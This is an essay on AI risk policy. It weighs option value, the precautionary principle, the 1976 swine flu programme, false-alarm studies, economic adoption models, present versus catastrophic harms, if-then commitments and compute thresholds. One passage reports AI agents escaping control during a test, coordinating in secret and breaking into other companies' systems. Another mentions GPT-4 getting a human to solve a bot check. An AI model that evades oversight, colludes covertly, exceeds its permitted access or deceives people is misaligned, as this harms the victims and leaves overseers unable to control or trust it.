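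Suppose the owner of a forest can earn 100 by felling it now. If it is left standing, it will turn out to be worth either 160 or nothing, with equal chances, and the owner will learn which in a year. Its average value is 80, which is less than the owner would earn by felling it now. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and fell it if it doesn't. Even if the timber earns only 95 by then, waiting is worth 127.5 on average. The extra 27.5 is the option value of waiting. Waiting has this value even for an owner who doesn't dislike risk, as long as they expect to learn something useful.

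In this example caution preserves flexibility, because a standing forest can still be felled later. With a new technology, either choice may be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model's published weights, so option value favours withholding them until testers know more. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research as irreversible too, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

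But a rule can be permanent too, because the agency that enforces it and the companies that have adapted to it will often defend it after it is no longer needed. Some forgone benefits are also permanent. A patient who dies while regulators hold up a useful medicine gains nothing from its later approval. In such cases, option value (the value of keeping choices open) favours postponing the rule. Whether irreversibility favours acting early or waiting therefore depends on which choice would be harder to undo and what people would learn in the meantime.

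In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee what will need changing. By the time they know, they have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

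The evidence dilemma leaves out the rising cost of acting. If late action costs ten times as much as early action in the example above, waiting is better only if it still prevents more than 90% of the loss. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply. That is sensible, but it helps little once a technology's makers have chosen a design that is hard to correct.

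### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to put off action against serious harm. The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment from 1992. Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026) quotes it as holding that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under this form, a government can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it can still compare costs with benefits.

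A strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof by forbidding an activity that might do serious damage until somebody shows that it will not. A paper from the Independent Institute, a free-market American think tank, attributes a version of this rule to the principle's staunchest supporters.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries some risk of serious damage. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes a case that illustrates this, although it doesn't use the case for that purpose. Nitrites in cured meat stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites also react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. The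 strong form would forbid both using nitrites and banning them.

American regulators compared the two risks instead. In 1978 they lowered the permitted amount and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. With a new medicine, for instance, they may think of its side effects and forget the patients who go without it.

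The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting when the principle applies. In his version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The threats must also be realistic, which excludes imaginary disasters on either side. These limits answer Sunstein's logical objection. But people disagree about whether the second condition holds for AI. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about the gains, so the decision again depends on the size of C.

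Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, requires consistency, meaning that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to restrict AI, the restriction must not create a plausible route to catastrophe itself. Safety testing before release would easily meet this requirement, but a permanent worldwide ban might not, since enforcing it could lead to war and it would also stop research that might prevent other disasters. Steel's rule is therefore most useful to people who want modest precautions.

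### A higher bar for anticipated harm

Kapoor and Narayanan also want the standard to depend on the measure. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI will change employment slowly, but he thinks its dangers justify keeping some products off the market.

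They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harm only anticipated, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out precaution altogether, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to restricting AI models is that it would be burdensome and prevent little. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and inspection, but governments could at least control enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to license releases and restrict open models, and they would probably keep adding restrictions as AI improved. Kapoor and Narayanan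 also recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

In the model's terms, they claim that C is high and that e, the share of the loss that early action prevents, is low. Whether e is low depends on what people do with the time gained. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview to repair software, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such delays can help defenders. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention.

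Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, for example by paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids. This is early action too, since taxpayers would pay before most of the harm occurs. But it burdens fewer people than restrictions do, and much of it would be useful even if the warnings about AI proved wrong. They acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies and legislators to cooperate, and that the American government has been bad at this.

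### Swine flu in 1976

The best-documented false alarm began in January 1976, when soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with influenza. One died after a forced march. David Sencer and Donald Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that laboratory tests in February found a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The new virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns. Sencer was the director of the CDC, and Millar helped him run the vaccination programme that followed.

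The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once manufacturers had enough warning to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The advisers had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished that year's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could not start again for months. The advisers recommended vaccinating the whole population, though one wanted to stockpile the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic.

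President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. Researchers in England injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild.

The government later commissioned a study of these decisions from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978). In its closing chapter, *Reflections*, they conclude that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine at once because of the eggs, but the government could have waited before injecting people. Officials also told Ford that a pandemic was possible without saying how likely it was, so when the summer passed without another outbreak, he had no earlier estimate to revise.

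One scientist described the advisers' logic to Neustadt and Fineberg as a table of four outcomes. The only bad outcome was a pandemic without a vaccination programme, while a programme without a pandemic counted as harmless. Treating a false alarm as harmless sets C to zero in the decision model, which makes early action right however unlikely the threat is. The strong precautionary principle rests on the same mistake.

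Acting on the swine flu warning in 1976 also did harm. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which made the public suspicious. The programme then vaccinated 40 to 45 million people in about ten weeks. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the vaccinations on 16 December. *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reports that about 450 vaccinated people developed the syndrome and cites a CDC estimate of about one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That implies 400 to 450 additional cases, so the vaccine probably caused most of them.

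Hansen and Tickner's figures allow a rough calculation. The vaccinations cost the federal government over $100 million and state and local governments $24 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion, and killed about 70,000 and 33,000 people. If the programme could have prevented a loss of that size, it was better than doing nothing as long as the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 3% to 6%. The true threshold was higher, since no vaccine programme prevents every case.

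The advisers could also have chosen to stockpile the vaccine. They would still have had to pay most of the manufacturing costs, but would have avoided the injuries unless a pandemic came. How much protection stockpiling would have given up depends on s. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the available doses when massive outbreaks began, so Sencer had reason to fear being late. But sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak.

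Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves debate, but they prefer overreaction to underreaction when lives are at stake. They are defending their own programme, and the next administration dismissed Sencer over it. Making the vaccine still looks reasonable, but it is much harder to defend injecting more than 40 million people before the virus had appeared anywhere else.

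A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. In 2009, World Health Organization officials calculated that another swine flu might kill two to seven million people. The official death count reached only about 18,000, though later estimates were in the hundreds of thousands. According to Mindplex, critics nicknamed the agency the "World Hysteria Organization", and the American radio host Dennis Prager used the same joke against Covid warnings in March 2020.

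### How often regulators raise false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out whether precaution often goes wrong. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and interviews with experts. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For this evidence, they preferred reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then journal articles.

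Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, which gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
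| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were an American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned. Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle.

The study's 88 cases do not support such a broad conclusion. They came largely from critics of regulation, so the study measures how often those critics were right. To measure how often precaution fails, researchers would have to start from a complete list of precautionary rules and check the outcome of each. The study also leaves out false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. Fear of the measles vaccine, for example, led many British parents not to vaccinate their children.

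Four of the 88 cases, about 5%, were false alarms, but the share would rise to 41% if all 32 unsettled cases also proved to be false alarms. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) adds that some of the "real" risks may not exist. He objects that Hansen and colleagues treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner admit that the classification is partly subjective, but are confident that few of the 88 are false alarms.

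They also suggest that regulators can quickly correct excessive rules, but in two of their own cases this took more than a decade. The saccharin warning label dates from 1977, and Congress did not abolish it until 2000. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no further irradiated foods until the 1980s. Neither mistake did great harm, partly because people had alternatives. They could still buy saccharin, and better hygiene could provide much of the same protection as irradiation.

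### Economic models of the choice for AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) calculates how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. In its main example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster, if it happens, arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses the technology. Half of these sectors then cannot stop using the technology.

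By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

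In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so faster improvement also makes it more dangerous. Most of the benefits then lie far in the future, and a few years' delay loses little in comparison. When they assume small damages, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

The long delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which means the first users would run a risk for no gain. Under the paper's formula, even the safest sector would wait about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. AI is already useful, which is a reason to expect a shorter delay.

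A further assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that they learn only by using it. Suppose that each period of use brings a benefit of 1, and damage of 10 if the technology is harmful. For a single period, using it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If a first period of full use would reveal whether it is harmful, and people could then stop, it is worth trying if the chance is below 18%, because a safe technology would bring benefits in a second period too. If people cannot stop, there is again more reason for caution, though a limited trial may still be worthwhile.

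Some of AI's possible harms can be studied before release, while others appear only with use. A company can test in private whether a model finds software flaws, but nobody can discover in a laboratory how years of using AI will affect schoolchildren's education. A reversible trial in some schools would provide better evidence of that than a longer wait.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He uses Covid as a comparison. The United States gave up about 4% of its annual output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head.

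In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, although this lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also drew values for the main assumptions at random 10 million times. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the draws.

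The amount worth spending depends heavily on the size of the risk. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, Jones's formula gives 8.3% of output at a risk of 0.5% and nothing below about 0.24%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reliably estimate this probability, policymakers cannot use the model to set a budget. The model does show that a risk well below 1% can justify large spending, without counting future generations, provided the spending works. Covid is also a doubtful benchmark, as Jones partly concedes, because nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to spend.

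Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that Covid or ordinary safety rules show what people will pay to prevent extinction. She looks instead at American spending on deflecting asteroids. By her generous estimate, $3 billion lowered the chance of a strike that would wipe out the American population by about 1 in 80,000 over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. Her estimate is based on what the government has chosen to pay, which may be too little, likely in part because a country that pays to deflect an asteroid, or to make AI safer, also protects countries that pay nothing.

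## The case for putting present harms first

Jones and Chevalier ask how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that may never come. Other researchers would start with the people AI systems have already hurt. Besides doubting forecasts, they argue that these victims are identifiable, that a company or public authority is usually responsible, and that outsiders can check whether a remedy works.

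### The 2023 statement and its successors

"Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, compared language models to parrots that string words together without understanding them. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The four researchers replied three days later on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded.

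They agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. But they objected that it warned of imagined "powerful digital minds" and mentioned none of the harm companies were already doing, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they train and design their models and hold them responsible for what those models produce. In their view, talk of a machine with a mind of its own shifts blame away from the people who built it. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants at automated borders.

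Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a fuller philosophical case for this position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then discuss how to control it and stop asking which systems they want and who should build them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use.

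President Trump and leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Two days later, Democracy Now! published an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), in which Gebru said the companies were marketing unreliable systems as all-powerful while lobbying to police themselves, so that they could avoid liability under existing laws.

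One part of the 2023 statement is out of date. By late 2026 AI was solving open problems in mathematics, so "human-competitive intelligence" was no longer imaginary, at least for some kinds of work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that many critics still think describing language models as next-word predictors proves that they cannot matter much. But the case for putting present harms first does not require AI to be weak, because a very capable system can also discriminate, and its maker can be just as responsible.

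### Three documented harms

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred image from a shop's camera, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on such matches alone.

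Gebru had helped expose a related weakness two years before the arrest. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' programs for telling men's faces from women's. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a little over a year later, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not in the first test had error rates of 23% and 31% for the same group. The difference is fairly good evidence that publishing the results made companies improve their products, although sorting faces by sex is a different task from identifying a suspect.

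Software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care caused less visible harm. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. It used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer added measures of health to the prediction, the bias fell by 84%.

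A court later considered the 2023 statement's complaint about stolen data. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was lawful "fair use", but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The case supports Gebru's point that existing law can make an AI company pay, though the judge rejected the plaintiffs' broader objection to the training.

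None of these cases shows how common such harm is, and careless police work contributed to Williams's arrest. Still, each shows who was hurt, what caused the harm and whose decision led to it.

Some recent harms are of a kind that the 2023 statement called hypothetical. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and broke into the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. An investigation found that about 1,200 agents took part and had planned the attack on secret message boards they had built. Agents from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other companies' systems. The damage seems to have been limited, but it did happen, so anyone who puts present harms first now has to include those caused by AI systems that escape control.

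### Four separate claims

People who want to put present harms first often combine four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms matter more morally | A reason why the date of an injury changes what people owe the victim | Cases in which people owe just as much to future victims |
| Present harms are better evidenced | Court records and measurements that projections lack | Projected harms with a tested mechanism, or present ones nobody can measure |
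| Concern about the future crowds out concern about the present | Money or hearings for present harms falling because attention to future ones rose | Both rising together |
| Fixing present harms prepares for larger ones | The same laws, staff and tests working for both | Large dangers that need measures of their own |

Loi and colleagues defend the moral claim by arguing that gains elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They are answering longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Longtermists sometimes multiply a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, which makes any harm confined to the present look trivial by comparison.

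This is a strong objection to sacrificing living people for trillions of hypothetical ones. But it is not a reason to put today's harm ahead of harm expected in five years, because most of the later victims are already alive and have the same rights. If a company knows that its buried waste will poison a family's well in 2031, the delay does not excuse it. The company might be unsure whether the waste will reach the well, but that uncertainty is about the evidence rather than about when the harm would occur.

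Present harms are clearly better supported by evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Loi and colleagues distrust numerical estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The philosopher Huw Price accepts that such numbers are rough but thinks people have to use them anyway. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. Neither group had large trials to rely on, but they still had to decide whether to launch Challenger.

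For AI that might threaten everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Nobody can currently show that AI is that safe. His rule is therefore a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it can't determine how much money to spend on it or which law to pass. Evidence of present harm is more useful for those decisions because it often points to a particular fault and somebody who can correct it.

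### Testing whether one concern crowds out the other

Morris (2026), in *VET*, warns that stories of AI doom might distract from problems more relevant to most people, such as effects on their health and relationships. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether they do in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

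Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

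The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how those headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
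| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits crowding out. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051) and did not recur in June. The June result implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

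The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also express maximum concern about every danger, whereas legislative committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, so what they devote to one danger is not available for another.

Loi and colleagues offer some evidence about money and access. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's AI forums in 2023. These facts show influence, but they don't show that present harms received less money or attention as a result. The money might otherwise have gone to global health, and only one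 of the nine forums was devoted to doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. A proper test would compare budgets and committee time before and after attention to catastrophe rose.

Attention to one danger can also increase attention to others. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, though hostile to talk of doom, concedes that the alarm of 2026 led more lawmakers to discuss regulation seriously and was followed by new action in states and cities. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with nearer harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health. People who fear extinction may therefore gain public support by talking about present harms. Attention to one danger may still sometimes crowd out attention to another, but these findings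 weaken the assumption that total attention to AI is fixed.

### Who profits from alarm and from delay

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender accusing companies of pointing to future dangers to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders reply that they are only warning people about what is coming.

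Frightening stories can advertise a product. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses OpenAI's account of how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. The company's safety document left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. Loi and colleagues add that warnings of extinction do not threaten profits, because the profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't.

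Events in 2026 made the argument that warnings about AI risk are marketing less convincing. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that posts by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, drew more than 100 million views. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made the warnings terrible marketing.

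Companies can also profit when governments wait, as tobacco companies did. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that AI companies may gain influence over which risks regulators consider and which remedies seem feasible. A company can benefit from both alarm and delay by warning of a distant catastrophe and offering voluntary standards as the answer. The critics have interests too. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can get book deals and jobs with campaign groups, and Transformer suggests that researchers who expect rapid progress tend to move to industry, leaving universities too sceptical and companies too optimistic.

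These motives affect how much a statement counts as evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If a company would warn about it whether or not it was real, the warning provides no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall because the company profits from alarm. If the company would issue the warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to 14%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from a company that profits from delay.

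A statement deserves more weight when it could cost the speaker money. Ghaffary reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for a way to slow development, even though a slowdown might reduce the value of their own shares. Their signatures are good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Evidence that others can check deserves even more weight. The Contrarian accuses OpenAI of using the Hugging Face attack to hint that the dangerous future had arrived, but independent researchers wrote the most detailed account of the attack and found that it was bigger than people had thought.

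### Whether present remedies prepare for larger dangers

Loi and colleagues hope that work on present harms will create institutions that can deal with whatever comes later. They also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe, if violations of human rights weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat to humanity. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. But this is a projection with several uncertain steps, so the evidence for it cannot be as strong as the evidence for a harm established in court.

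Some remedies cover more kinds of danger than others. A duty to report serious incidents would apply both to a biased hospital program and to agents that break into another company. Independent testers could examine both, and the disclosure rules in the 2023 statement would help them. But Detroit's rule on arrests would not stop a cyberattack, and a law against discrimination would not keep a dangerous buyer from getting the materials for a biological weapon. Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay for damage much larger than its assets.

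Price would therefore have the same community work on both kinds of danger, partly because decisions about AI now may restrict later choices. In the year 2000 computer problem, for example, many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. According to ITWeb, predictions of a computer apocalypse made an ordinary, repairable fault seem beyond human control. But programmers made many of the repairs before 2000, when most of the harm was only projected. They could do this because they knew the cause and the date, and could test their repairs by setting a computer's clock forward.

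## Policies that tie action to warning signs

Unlike the programmers who prepared for the year 2000, people who worry about AI have no date to work towards. Some policies therefore postpone restrictions and use the time to gather evidence, or specify in advance which warning sign will trigger a restriction. Others fund defences that would be useful even if the warning sign never appeared.

### Rules about how developers work

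Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

Thin evidence counts against substantive rules, such as bans, but may favour process rules, such as registration. Banning a harmless model does far more harm than requiring its developer to register it, because a ban takes something from everyone who would have used the model, while registration only gives the developer some pointless paperwork. Through registration, the government also learns which models exist and who makes them, which it would need to know before it could justify a ban. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can accept registration and still oppose a ban.

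Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including registration, risk assessments by outsiders, whistleblower protection and prompt reporting of serious incidents. One measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a careless company would stand out. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI risks.

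One objection is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. They also argue that the burden is light because the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. This second reply is weaker, given Anthropic's experience writing safety rules for its own future models. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei roughly estimates that requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, and he says some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Fixing such problems in a law would require a legislature to amend it, which is harder than a company rewriting its own list, so the burden of process rules stays light only if they are short and easy to revise.

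### If-then commitments and compute thresholds

A promise tied to a trigger specifies in advance what will happen if certain evidence appears. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described such promises as if-then commitments. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, its developer must delay releasing or even developing it until specified safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

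People can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects the ability next year and someone who never expects it can both sign, because the sceptic doesn't expect to have to act on it. They still have to agree on how to tell whether the ability has arrived. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 did so without proof that the safeguards were needed, and a company that waited for proof would have acted later under the same commitment.

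Several laws and proposals use a cruder condition, the amount of computing used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Casper and colleagues accept that computing is a poor measure of danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves. They add that mistakes are harmless when a rule only governs process, because some companies will just file unnecessary paperwork.

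That argument addresses harmless models above the threshold but not dangerous ones below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's current law sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so most of these models would fall below it. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more models each year.

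Anthropic's June 2026 proposal sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wants the government to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually to base them on measured abilities instead of the amount of computing.

### Defences that help under either forecast

A policy triggered by warning signs works only if somebody recognises the danger in time. Resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, depends less on forecasting because its defences help whichever forecast is right. A stock of masks, for example, is useful in a natural epidemic, after a laboratory accident or during an attack planned with AI.

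Anthropic's proposal lists several such defences. Against biological attacks, it recommends that companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, and that governments set up early-warning systems for outbreaks and stock protective equipment. Against cyberattacks, it recommends repairing open-source and outdated software and helping the critical infrastructure operators with the least money. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admits its plans for AI systems that escape control are much less developed. Resilience is easiest to plan against dangers already known from other causes, and it helps least against the unfamiliar dangers that most worry many advocates of early action.

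Weyl, Evans and White argue in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) that preparing institutions for AI gets a tiny fraction of the money spent on making AI more capable. They add that even Amodei, in his essay, lists fields that need rethinking without examining what that would require.

Weyl and colleagues give the example of Taiwan, where volunteer programmers helped to calm a political crisis over a trade deal with China in 2014. Their tools for online consultation grew into a public system that later helped people check rumours. During the pandemic, the same infrastructure provided live maps of where to find masks, a use nobody had planned for. Weyl and colleagues cite India's digital identity system as a warning. It brought banking to hundreds of millions of people, but when it failed to recognise some of the poorest, they lost food rations and pensions. Most of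 the reforms they chose succeeded, so their examples show that general preparation can help but not how often it does.

### From SB 1047 to compulsory tests

California has tried both kinds of regulation. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It was substantive because it would also have required them to hold back any model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

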